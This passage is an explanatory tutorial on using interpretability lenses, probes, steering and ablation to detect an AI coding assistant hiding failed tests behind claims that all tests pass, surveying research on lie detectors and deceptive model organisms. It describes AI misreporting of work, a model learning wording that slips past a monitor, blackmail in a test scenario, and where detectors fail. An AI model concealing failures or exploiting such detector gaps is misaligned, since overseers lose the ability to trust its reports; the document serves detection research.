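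s = (u_fake − u_honest) · norm(h)

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out the normalisation. Let u_fake = (2, 0, 2) and u_honest = (0, 2, 2), so that the third entry is the common part. An honest report has the activation (1, 2, 5) and a false one has (2, 1, 1). With u_fake alone, the honest report scores 12 and the false one 6, which is the wrong order. With u_fake − u_honest, the honest report scores −2 and the false one 2.

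The same method works for sets of words. The company can average the directions of several words for concealment and subtract the average of several words for openness. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues also use a cruder score, which counts how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" appear among the ten highest-ranked tokens. This count is easy to read, but it is not a projection, and it does not change when a word rises from 500th place to 11th.

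### Choosing the words

For the hidden test failure, words for concealment, such as "hiding", "secretly" or "pretend", are closer to the target behaviour than "failed" or "error". Those two are the obvious candidates but probably the worst, because they should score high whenever the log contains a failure, even when the assistant reports it.

Some words for deception have an innocent meaning in software. Gurnee and colleagues used a list of words including "fake", "mock" and "dummy" to find signs that a model had recognised a staged scenario. Programmers use these words for stand-in objects in tests, so they could score high in a coding transcript even when the work is honest. "Hidden" has the same problem, because of hidden files and hidden tests. Even outside its programming sense, "fake" can refer to different things. In their audits, it appeared both when a model read planted search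 results and when a model invented a bug, and only the second case resembles the company's.

The list also has to match the model's tokens. A capitalized word may be a different token from its lowercase form, and many longer words are split into several tokens, which is why the list for staged scenarios contains "fak", "fict" and "hypoth". Gurnee and colleagues drew that list from tokens that ranked in the top 20 on the same six prompts they then studied. This is reasonable for exploring a case, but to build a detector, the company should pick its words on one batch of transcripts and test them on another, because words chosen to fit one batch will work better on that batch than on new transcripts.

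The choice can determine whether the method appears to work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applied the Jacobian lens to one model with two word-based scores, one taken from Anthropic's work and the other computed as a difference between extended word lists. It tested how well each score predicted, from the tokens that open the assistant's turn, whether the model would later write a particular marker.

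| Test set | AUROC, Anthropic's readout | AUROC, extended difference |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.676 | 0.821 |
| BBH | 0.542 | 0.777 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.519 | 0.657 |
| Triggers | 0.446 | 0.516 |
| Median | 0.531 | 0.717 |

From the first score alone, a researcher might have concluded that the lens could barely read this behaviour, even though the activations and the lens were the same in both columns. On Triggers, neither score clearly beats guessing, and a researcher cannot tell from the scores whether the words are wrong or the signal is missing. Researchers therefore still need a few labelled cases, if only to tell a bad word list from a good one.

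### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens assumes that every layer stores a concept in the same coordinates as the final layer. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, names this assumption as the method's main limitation. Belrose and colleagues found that the assumption fails in several ways. The patterns of variation among activations differ more between layers that are further apart, and they often change sharply just before the output. A few entries with extremely large variance are spread unevenly across layers and can dominate the result. The later layers' additions also do not average to zero, so omitting them gives the unembedding step an unusual input.

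In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. The lens is also biased towards some words regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues found that, at most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities it gives to tokens differed from the final layer's averages by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model differ by only 0.0068 bits.

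A constant preference for "fake" has little effect when the company ranks transcripts by a projection at one layer, because it raises all scores alike. But it distorts top-ten counts and makes scores from different layers hard to compare. The safest comparison is with clean transcripts at the same layer.

### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues correct the coordinates by inserting a fitted map between the activation and the unembedding step:

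tuned lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(Ah + b))

The vector b stands in for the average of the missing additions, and the matrix A translates the layer's coordinates into those of the final layer. Each layer gets its own A and b. If p_v is the probability that the full model gives token v, and q_v the one from the lens, training minimises the average over many texts of

Σ p_v log(p_v / q_v)

which is zero when the two agree. The model's own output serves as the target, so this takes no labels either. In the original work, each lens trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens, or 66 million tokens in all. Its predictions came much closer to the final output than the logit lens's, and the preference for certain words shrank.

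The map changes the direction for each word. Since u · (Ah) = (Aᵀu) · h, the score for "fake" now projects the activation onto Aᵀu_fake instead of u_fake. (Aᵀ is A with its rows and columns exchanged.)

### The Jacobian lens

The tuned lens estimates the output that usually follows from a given activation, while the Jacobian lens estimates how the output would change if the activation changed slightly. A change to one entry of the activation at layer ℓ and position t passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activation at that position and every later one. For very small changes, the shift is proportional to the change, and the Jacobian is the matrix of these proportions. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in entry i of the final activation per unit change in entry j at layer ℓ.

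A Jacobian from one prompt mixes two things, the model's general tendency to express a concept and the use that this prompt makes of it. To isolate the first, Gurnee and colleagues average:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The average runs over positions t, over the same and all later positions t′, and over a thousand prompts of 128 tokens each. The lens then applies the usual last step:

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h))

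The direction for "fake" at layer ℓ is J_ℓᵀu_fake. If J_ℓ is the identity matrix, this direction is u_fake, as in the logit lens. Suppose activations have two entries, and a middle layer stores "fake" in the first, while the unembedding direction u_fake = (0, 1) reads the second. The activation (3, 0) then scores 0 under the logit lens. If the later layers move the first entry into the second, J_ℓ does the same, turning (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the score is 3.

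The tuned lens and the Jacobian lens are both fitted linear maps, but they can give completely different results. Suppose, in another invented case, that an entry x is 2 when the text implies France and 0 otherwise, and that the later layers add 5 to the score for "Paris" whenever x exceeds 1. Over many texts, the score for "Paris" rises by 5 as x goes from 0 to 2, so a fitted line has a slope of 2.5, and the tuned lens shows "Paris" as soon as the activation contains France. A tiny change to x at either value doesn't cross the threshold, so the derivative is zero and the Jacobian lens doesn't show "Paris". It can still show "France", because the residual stream carries x forward. This difference matters when an assistant conceals a failure. If it is about to write "All tests pass", the tuned lens will tend to show "pass", but the company wants to know what else the activation contains.

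Fitting the Jacobian lens takes one backward pass (the computation that yields derivatives) per prompt for each entry of the activation. He et al. needed about 11 GPU-hours for 100 prompts on a model with 9 billion parameters, and estimate 110 GPU-hours for 1,000 prompts. Far fewer prompts may be enough, since Gurnee et al. found that a Jacobian lens fitted on ten prompts beat both other lenses. Once the company has the matrix, scoring a token for one word takes a single inner product.

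The text used for fitting also affects the readings. He et al. fitted Jacobian lenses to English and to Chinese text and applied them to the same activations of Ministral-3-8B. The top tokens differed on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer, compared with 1% to 10% for two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language. Often the two tokens were translations of each other. For a Chinese prompt about the capital of the United Kingdom, Qwen3.5-9B's English lens showed "London" and its Chinese lens showed the Chinese word for London. An English word list should therefore be used with a lens fitted to English, and a threshold chosen for one lens may not work for another.

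Researchers have already proposed ways to improve the average Jacobian. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) reports that the signal is in a small share of position pairs, so it keeps only the pairs with the largest Jacobians and treats the rest as noise. The J++-lens, described in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight maps with fitted weights.

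### How the three lenses compare

Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts for which they knew an intermediate step that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. They checked how high each lens ranked that step at any layer.

| | Logit lens | Tuned lens | Jacobian lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map before the unembedding step | Identity | Fitted to predict the final output | Average effect on present and later outputs |
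| Text for fitting | None | About 66 million tokens in the original work | 128,000 tokens |
| Recovering the unspoken step | Second | Worst | Best on all six sets |
| Predicting the model's next token | Middle, through most layers | Best | Worst, through most layers |

One prompt required the model to identify Mars from a description and then name its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but only fragments of words below 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onward. On two of the six sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break, the tuned lens recovered almost nothing. In the earliest layers, its matrix hardly differed from the identity, and its advantage in predicting the next token came from b alone, which is the same for every text.

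The Jacobian lens beat the logit lens modestly on two sets and substantially on the other four. On multi-step questions, removing its directions from the activations also changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions, which suggests that its directions are closer to what the model computes with. The intermediate steps tested were all single tokens. This suits every lens, but the results may overstate how well any of them would detect a vaguer behaviour. On another model, Minerva-7B, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) counted the prompts on which each lens detected an answer that the model had suppressed. The Jacobian lens was slightly ahead in every range of layers, with 25 prompts against 21 at best.

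### Nanda's review and two attempts to replicate

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, wrote *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* at Anthropic's request. He accepts that models keep intermediate results in a kind of working memory and that the Jacobian lens reads it better than the logit lens does. He attributes most of the measured advantage to the later positions included in the Jacobian lens's average, because a version restricted to the present token did only slightly better than the logit lens. This suits the company's problem, since the assistant could mention a concealed failure later but doesn't mention it now.

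Nanda is more cautious about practical use. Nanda expects the lens to miss important things and to produce many false positives, some from errors in the method and some from people misreading the words. The review recommends using the lens to suggest explanations early in an investigation and other methods to confirm them. For the company, that would mean reading the transcripts in which "hiding" scores high rather than counting them as cases. Nanda also suggests giving a language model the top ten tokens at every position and asking it to look for anything suspicious. This avoids a fixed word list but requires running another model.

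Nanda and two junior researchers fitted the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B using 25 prompts. They replicated the results of the tests with several languages and with misspelled words, but not those of the poetry and arithmetic tests, perhaps because of mistakes in the setup or because the model is weaker. On two-step factual questions, swapping the direction for the intermediate step changed the answer, but swapping the direction for the answer itself always worked better. Nanda suspects the questions were too easy because they used pairs, such as France and Paris, that are already related in the vocabulary. The core result therefore holds outside Anthropic's models, but not for every task.

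An independent test of the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 had worse results. It compared how highly the Jacobian lens and the logit lens ranked the model's own next token on 60 prompts. The logit lens did better at all 11 layers tested in the small version and at 22 of 23 in the medium one, and at the remaining layer the median ranks were 220 and 221. Refitting on 150 texts instead of 30 made no difference. This is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens, because Gurnee and colleagues also found it worst at predicting the next token. The Jacobian lens also did worse at predicting the tokens one to five places ahead, which is stronger evidence against it because its average includes effects on later positions. Neither measure tests whether a lens can detect intermediate steps that the model doesn't write out, and GPT-2 is a small model on which the logit lens works unusually well.

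In the GPT-2 experiment, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries in J_ℓ made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. It won by returning only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas, which rank well because they are common. Anyone who scores transcripts by word ranks should therefore check the words before trusting the score.

### What a word's direction misses

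The standard lenses have one direction per token, and a word like "cover-up" may not be a single token. In one of Anthropic's transcripts, blackmail showed up only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this with a "template lens". For each of about 12,700 words, they had a language model write short passages that the word would naturally continue, then averaged the activations at the end of those passages. Each word's direction is a whitened difference in means, computed as for a probe whose label is "about to say this word". The template lens read words of up to four tokens about equally well, while the Jacobian lens got sharply worse as words got longer. But the template lens sometimes skips ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does.

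A token can also have several senses. "Bug" has the same unembedding direction whether the text is about insects or software, so its score cannot separate the two, although the activation does differ between them. He and colleagues split unembedding directions into smaller components and used the eight most informative components for each sense of a word. On Qwen3.5-2B, these identified the right sense in 89.9% of new contexts, averaged so that each sense counts equally, compared with 95.8% for a classifier using the whole activation. The same approach might separate a fake object in a test from a fake result in a report, though nobody appears to have tried this.

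In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens was useful only from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. It gave mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and in the last few it showed the token the model was about to write. A score for "passed" there may show only that the assistant is about to write "passed".

Within that range, the lens accounts for little of what an activation contains. About 25 word directions at a time stood out from chance, and together they never explained more than 10% of the variance, after subtracting what random directions would explain. This small share can still strongly affect the model's answers. The researchers split the representation of a concept into a part made of word directions, which held 6–7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the word-direction part brought the new concept into the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with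 5% for swapping the remainder.

Other computations bypass the word directions. Given text with lines of a fixed width, the model broke its own lines at about the right place, so it must have kept track of their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens. They did appear when the model was asked for the length. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a well-practised bad behaviour might run automatically too. If training had made an assistant leave failures out of its reports by habit, the word "hiding" might never score high.

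### When a probe finds what the lens does not

Suppose the company later collects labels and trains a probe that separates false reports from honest ones almost perfectly, while every word list does little better than guessing. Then the activations contain the information, but not in a form that the model's output step turns into the listed words.

In *Which Way Did It Move?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed video models a simple object moving left, right, up or down and asked for the direction as a multiple-choice question with shuffled options. In one model, probes on the activation that produces the answer identified the direction with an average accuracy of 95.3%. The model answered correctly 27.6% of the time, against 25% for guessing, and the logit lens was also near chance. After fine-tuning on synthetic videos, the model's accuracy rose to 99.7%, and in the last layers the lens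 matched the probe's accuracy. The probe decoded the direction of motion, while the lens decoded the letter of the correct option, so the gap before fine-tuning shows that the model had not connected the direction to the letter.

An assistant might similarly represent a failed test in its activations without connecting it to the sentence "All tests pass" in its report. A probe would then detect the failure, but the lens would show no sign of "false" or "hiding". This would be only weak evidence of a careless report rather than a concealed failure, because the line-length test shows that a model can use information that never appears in the lens. The probe's success wouldn't distinguish the two either, because, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) notes, probing measures whether information is available in the activations, not whether the model uses it.

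The gap may also come from how the model stores the concept. To measure this, *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) trains a small nonlinear network to correct the activation before the unembedding step, and calls the gain in accuracy the "probe gap". It argues that when the probe gap is large, adding a direction to the activations is unlikely to change what the model does. But *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found that some directions make a model carry out a task even though the logit lens cannot read the task from its activations. It used a simple tuned lens to check that mismatched coordinates were not the cause. Failing to read a concept with a lens is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a usable direction for it.

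The company can also apply the lens to the probe's direction to see which tokens it promotes. If they are "failed" and "error", the probe probably detects failures rather than their concealment. An uninterpretable result is less informative. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) applied the lens to directions that a model had acquired in fine-tuning. For a model trained to make safe choices, the top tokens included "cautious" and "lowering". They found no interpretable tokens for the other tasks, although some of those directions also changed the model's behaviour.

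## Checking that the score measures the behaviour

A readout can separate the company's labelled transcripts perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Transcripts with a hidden failure usually contain more talk of failure than clean ones, so a probe can detect that talk instead of the behaviour. Talk of failure is then a confound, because it also occurs in honest transcripts.

### A probe that flags honest reports

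In this invented example, activations have two entries. The first measures concealment and the second measures talk of failure. The positive examples average (1, 3). The negative examples are runs in which every test passed, and they average (0, 0), so the difference in means is (1, 3).

| Transcript (invented) | Activation | Score along (1, 3) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical hidden failure | (1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
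| Honest failure report | (0, 3) | 9 | 0 |
| Quiet concealment | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The probe (1, 3) makes no mistakes on examples like those in the training set. But in use, it would flag an assistant that openly reports a failure much more readily than one that hides a failure barely mentioned in its log.

The company can fix this by choosing negatives that match the positives in everything except the behaviour. If the negatives are honest failure reports at (0, 3), the difference in means becomes (1, 0). Both kinds of concealment then score 1, and both kinds of honest transcript score 0.

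### Matched negatives

Adding a few honest failure reports to the clean runs is not enough to fix a difference-in-means probe. With equal numbers of each, the negatives average (0, 1.5) and the probe becomes (1, 1.5), so the honest failure report scores 4.5 and the quiet concealment still scores 1. Logistic regression handles the mixture better because the widest gap between the positives and the negatives is along the first entry.

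Honest failure reports also differ in wording from false ones, because they don't claim that everything passes. The company therefore needs true claims of success among its negative examples too. Even then, a probe could succeed by adding up two harmless features, "the log contains a failure" and "the report claims success", because only false reports have both. Such a probe would detect false reports well, but it could not distinguish concealment from carelessness.

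von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, measured how much unmatched negatives can inflate a probe's results. They had models answer factual questions as themselves and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther. At first, the true answers followed an ordinary system prompt and the false ones followed the character's prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. Then they placed both answers after the character's prompt. In a separate test, the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong one obeyed it. Asked for 7 + 6 in square brackets, for example, the model's answer was either "(13)" or "[11]".

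The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B, where a high value means that true answers rank above false ones.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same prompt | Truth against compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
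| Simple facts, including ordered wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The probe in the third row was trained on matched pairs and still worked when the prompts matched. But it ranked almost every compliant wrong answer above the correct one, so it had partly learned to detect obedience. This matters for the company because a user may tell the assistant to "just make it pass", and a probe that counts obedience as honesty would give a low score to the concealment that follows.

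The last row is von Klinski and colleagues' own probe. Its training data include questions where the system prompt demands a wrong answer, so the true answer is not always the obedient one. The perfect score on the compliance test is unsurprising, since they designed the training data to remove that confound. The 0.976 is better evidence because the probe was not trained on the characters. Von Klinski and colleagues expect other confounds to remain. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three of their confound tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 with matched character prompts, and nobody has identified the reason.

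### Held-out topics and formats

Matching removes only the confounds that someone has thought of, but testing on material unlike the training data can expose others. The company could train the probe on Python projects and test it on Rust ones, or train it on reports written as paragraphs and test it on bulleted lists.

Format alone can make a large difference to a probe's performance. In the same experiments, a probe trained on bare factual statements had an AUROC of 0.628 on the characters' answers. Another probe, trained on the same statements presented as an assistant's replies and read at the token that ends each reply, reached 0.899.

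The wording of the training prompts can matter even more. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions that are supposed to show whether a model recognises a test. He wrote six ways of announcing an evaluation and six ways of suggesting ordinary use, then wrapped identical tasks in all 36 combinations. Two directions from the same combination, computed on different halves of the tasks, were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different combinations had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

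The choice of combination also changed the conclusions. Across four sizes of one model, the correlation between size and score was +0.94 with one combination and −0.82 with another. Noël estimated the reliability of comparisons between models on a scale where 1 means the score reflects only the model. With a single combination, reliability was 0.018. Adding unlimited test items would raise it only to 0.021, while adding unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A company that builds a concealment direction from one pair of instructions should therefore write many more pairs before collecting more transcripts.

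Passing on held-out material doesn't rule out a confound that is present in both the training and held-out material. If hidden failures come with longer logs in every project, a probe that detects only log length will score well on new projects too.

### Random-label controls

A probe can also score well by memorising its examples. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a control for this, using probes that sort words into 45 grammatical categories. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random category and keeps it wherever it appears, so "cat" might always belong to category 17. Because the categories are random, the probe has to memorise the category of each word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

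On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real categories and 71.2% on the random ones. The difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the network could have got most of its accuracy from memorising words. The control can also affect which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer beat its second by 0.6 points on the real task, but the first layer's selectivity was 5.4 points lower.

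For the company, the closest equivalent is to give each code repository a random label and use that label for its transcripts in both the training and test data. A probe that predicts these labels can recognise repositories, which would help it on the real task if some repositories have more hidden failures than others. This is another reason to keep related transcripts on the same side of the split for the real task. Shuffling the labels of individual transcripts is less informative and mainly catches programming errors that leak the labels, because every sound probe should then score about 50% on held-out data.

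Selectivity is only a rough guide to memorisation. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for the control task is pure memorisation, and that the task is unlike real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated the control task on a model with random weights and found much lower accuracy, so how easily a probe can memorise depends on the activations as well as the probe.

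High selectivity doesn't show which feature the probe detects either. The probe (1, 3) would pass the control easily, because talk of failure is a confound that is present in the activations, so the probe doesn't need to memorise anything. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the target property, but this inference isn't justified when the examples contain a confound.

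A direction taken from the vocabulary has no training labels to randomise, so Noël also scored directions that carry no information about the concept. These directions reproduced a substantial part of each published score for recognising a test, because the test items were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the other items were real user requests. The company can run the same check with directions for the words "violin" and "weather". If these separate hidden failures from honest reports almost as well as the direction for "hiding" does, the company's test set is too easy.

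### A baseline that reads only the text

The simplest baseline is a classifier that uses word counts and the length of the report. If it does as well as the probe, the company has no evidence that the activations add anything. A stronger baseline is a language model fine-tuned on the same labels and the same text.

In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) used a linear probe to predict, from the first 48 tokens of a small model's reasoning about logic puzzles, whether its eventual answer would be right. The probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the model's confidence in its own tokens. But a fine-tuned language model reading the same tokens did about as well as the probe. On a further 1,164 questions, the confidence measure combined with simple facts about the question also did about as well, which suggests that the probe may partly detect how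 difficult the question is.

Kirin compared right and wrong answers to the same question to rule out difficulty as an explanation for the probe's scores. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of 73 pairs. The company could do the same with several attempts at one task, as Jiang and colleagues did.

If the probe ties with the text baseline, the information is in the text, but the probe does not necessarily rely on superficial cues. For the hidden test failure, a tie with a strong language model is expected because the transcript contains all the evidence.

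### The situation or the coming action

The company might also want to stop a false report before the assistant writes it. The readout would then have to predict an action, which is harder than recognising situations where that action is common. Fomin, David and LeVi tested three readouts for this in *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, and got negative results for all of them.

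The first readout was the difference between the activations of a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and those of the original. It separated the two models perfectly (AUROC 1.000) but did not predict what the model would write. It never crossed its threshold in 143 contexts just before the assistant's turn, or in 342 cases where the model went on to continue an unsafe text.

One study trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on the last token of unsafe openings written for the model. The activations identified the topic of the prompt almost perfectly (0.999). The best probe for what the model would do next reached 0.801, but its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one topic and testing on another gave no improvement in five of the six pairings.

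The remaining readout used directions for emotions in Gemma-3-27B, in a scenario where the model could use a tool to commit blackmail. The directions had sensible meanings, but two versions of the scenario gave indistinguishable activations until their text first differed, because the same tokens produce the same activations in these models. If an assistant's decision to hide a failure depends on a test result, no readout can detect the decision before the result arrives.

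Fomin and colleagues limit their conclusions to these methods and scenarios. Scoring a finished report is easier than predicting whether a report will contain a false claim, because the claim is already in the text. The company should therefore treat a high score early in a transcript as a forecast only if it has compared attempts that start in the same situation and end differently.

### Steering and ablation

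The checks so far only compare scores. Steering and ablation change the activations and measure the effect on the model's behaviour. To steer, researchers add a multiple of the direction w to the residual stream while the model writes:

h → h + αw

If the assistant hides more failures as α grows, pushing along w can cause concealment. This doesn't show that the assistant uses w when nobody interferes, because a large enough push can change behaviour by disrupting other computations. In the blackmail scenario, the effect of the emotion directions looked less specific once Fomin and colleagues compared them with directions for cats, weather, sports and geography. A steering test therefore needs unrelated directions of the same length for comparison. If steering has no effect, the test is also inconclusive, because the layer or α may be wrong.

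Ablation tests whether the model needs the direction. If w has length one, the formula is

h → h − (w · h)w

which leaves no component along w. A fall in the rate of concealment would suggest that the assistant had been using that component. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved when nobody interrupted, and words such as "honest" and "integrity" appeared in the Jacobian lens. Removing the directions for the new concepts largely undid the improvement, which is good evidence that the model was using them.

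The result of an ablation depends on the cases tested. In the invented example, removing the direction (1, 3) from a typical hidden failure leaves (0, 0), so both the concealment and the talk of failure disappear. Removing it from the quiet concealment (1, 0) leaves (0.9, −0.3), so nine-tenths of the concealment remains.

A 2026 protocol uses ablation as a routine check that a direction is necessary for the behaviour. It starts with two versions of the direction, a plain difference in means and one corrected by a simple form of whitening, which removes the direction in which activations vary most within each class. If the two versions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the protocol uses the plain one. Otherwise it uses the corrected one. It then removes the chosen direction from the activations at every token and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in the behaviour's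 rate. If the interval includes zero or the change goes the wrong way, the protocol raises an alarm.

The protocol covered 22 cases from four model families, with refusal and sycophancy as the behaviours. In 17 cases, removing the direction reduced the behaviour, and in the other five the protocol flagged a problem. On Gemma-2, the plain direction for refusal could be used to detect and steer the behaviour, but removing it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, a problem that tests of detection and steering alone would not have revealed. Removing the corrected direction lowered the rate by 17 points.

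The cut-off of 0.80 came from these same cases, although any value between 0.55 and 0.92 would have led to the same choices. A probe that raises an alarm may still be useful for detection. The behaviour may depend on several directions, or later layers may rebuild what the ablation removed. A successful ablation also needs to be compared with ablating an unrelated direction, in case the intervention simply damages the model.

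The check needs many runs when the behaviour is rare. Suppose the assistant hides a failure in 1.8% of runs and ablating the direction halves that rate. In 1,000 runs with the direction and 1,000 without it, the company would expect 18 cases and 9, and the 95% interval for the difference would still include zero. Testing on staged tasks where concealment is common would be more practical, but the assistant may hide failures there for other reasons.

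### Why reading and steering can disagree

Part of the explanation is geometric. In the earlier invented example about report length, concealment moved the activation along (1, 0) and length moved it along (1, 1). The best readout was close to (1, −1), because that direction cancelled the effect of length. But (1, −1) equals 2 × (1, 0) − (1, 1), so adding it to the activation increases concealment by two units and also makes the report one unit shorter. Steering with (1, 0) changes only concealment, but the score along (1, 0) also rises with the length of the report.

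A model may also compute something that its later layers don't use. Kirin's probe predicted whether an answer would be right, but steering the model along directions derived from the probe did not improve its answers. Kirin compares the signal to a fuel gauge, which shows the fuel level but doesn't control it.

A readout can still be useful to the company as a detector even if steering with it doesn't change the assistant's behaviour. The causal tests matter if the company wants to claim that the direction is part of how the assistant conceals failures, or to prevent concealment by changing the activations.

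### Levinstein and Herrmann's objection

Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) argue in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that probes of this kind do not find what a model believes. They trained small neural networks on LLaMA 30B's activations to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

At the last layer, the probes classified 82.6% of ordinary scientific statements correctly but only 40.8% of negated ones, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 52.6%. The probes had apparently learned something that correlates with truth in simple sentences.

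Contrast-consistent search trains probes without truth labels. It looks for a score that behaves like a probability, so that the scores for a statement and its negation add up to one. In one test, the probes met this requirement almost perfectly, but their accuracy at telling true statements from false ones was between 50% and 57%. Most of the probes had learned to recognise which sentence contained the negation.

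They argue more broadly that better data cannot fully solve the problem. To train a probe, researchers need statements whose truth they can label with confidence, and nearly all of these are also commonly believed, easy to verify and acceptable to say. A probe for "true and commonly believed" would therefore pass the same tests as a probe for "true". Requiring consistent probabilities doesn't help, because for any property P, the probability that a statement is true and has P also sums to one with the probability that it is false or lacks P.

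Even an accurate probe might not be detecting a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts contain information from the uncle, but they are not his beliefs, because he doesn't act on them. Following the philosopher Harding, they propose that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the pattern carries information about the property, the model uses the pattern, and the pattern can misrepresent the property.

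von Klinski and colleagues partly answer the experimental part of the objection. They included negated statements and forced wrong answers in their training data, and their linear probe worked on characters that were not in that data. But their results for the earlier probes support the objection, and the unexplained failure on Gemma 4 suggests that removing known confounds may not be enough. Harding's second condition can also be tested, since ablating a direction measures whether a model uses it.

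Another reply is that a detector can be useful without measuring belief. In *Did You Lie*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) distinguish two hopes for lie detectors. The strong hope is that a detector can support confident claims about what a model believes. They consider this out of reach with current methods. The weak hope is that a detector can be one tool among several, and for that purpose a signal that merely accompanies lying is good enough.

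The company avoids some of the difficulty. People hold no common belief about whether a particular test failed, and the company can check the log even when the user has no idea. It can therefore label the cases that matter most, which Levinstein and Herrmann argue is impossible for truth in general. It can't label the assistant's motive as easily.

A probe that detects falsehood can also miss deception. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) found that some models can reliably deceive with statements that are misleading but not false. For example, an assistant might truthfully write "the new tests pass" but leave out that an old test now fails. A truth probe could correctly give this sentence a high score for truth.

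### Habits and behaviour the model does not treat as wrong

A trained deception probe, like the Jacobian lens, can miss habits. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, distinguish conditioned responses from actions chosen for their effect on someone's beliefs. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden, without any idea of what its owner thinks. An assistant could leave out failures from the same kind of habit.

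In one of their examples, a model summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured groups more critically, which the monitor did not penalise. It might have planned this, or it might have learned a reflex of using harsher language. The text looks the same in both cases, but the two may not share an internal signal that a deception probe could detect.

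The assistant might also not represent the omission as wrong, for example because it treats the failed test as unreliable or treats reports as lists of achievements. A probe for guilt or secrecy would then have nothing to detect, even though the report would still mislead the user. A probe trained on false reports could still work if it detects the contradiction between the report and the log.

The company can investigate which explanation applies by changing what the user knows and rerunning the task. If the assistant hides the failure only when the user can't see the log, it is responding to the user's knowledge. If it omits the failure just as often when the user has already seen it, a habit is more likely. Smith and colleagues caution that changing a prompt can also change what a model believes or lead it to play a role, so this test isn't conclusive.

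Cooney and colleagues found that lie detectors do much worse on models trained to lie than on models prompted to lie. They built 13 model organisms that mentioned a hidden behaviour in their written reasoning but denied it in their answers. Detectors based on activations or token probabilities had a median balanced accuracy of 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies but only 0.50–0.65 on these models, where 0.5 is guessing. Their own "Did you lie?" probe worked when they prompted a model to show one of these behaviours but failed after they trained the behaviour in, which suggests that the training itself caused the failure. They selected models that mentioned the behaviour in their reasoning, so the results may not apply to behaviours that never appear there.

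### Whether a readout survives further training

These results also mean the company cannot assume a readout will keep working after it updates the assistant. Training can move the representation of concealment to a different direction, or change which situations activate it. The company should keep a labelled set of transcripts, run the new model over it after each update, and compare the results with the old ones. It should also collect new cases, because the updated assistant may hide failures in ways the old transcripts don't contain.

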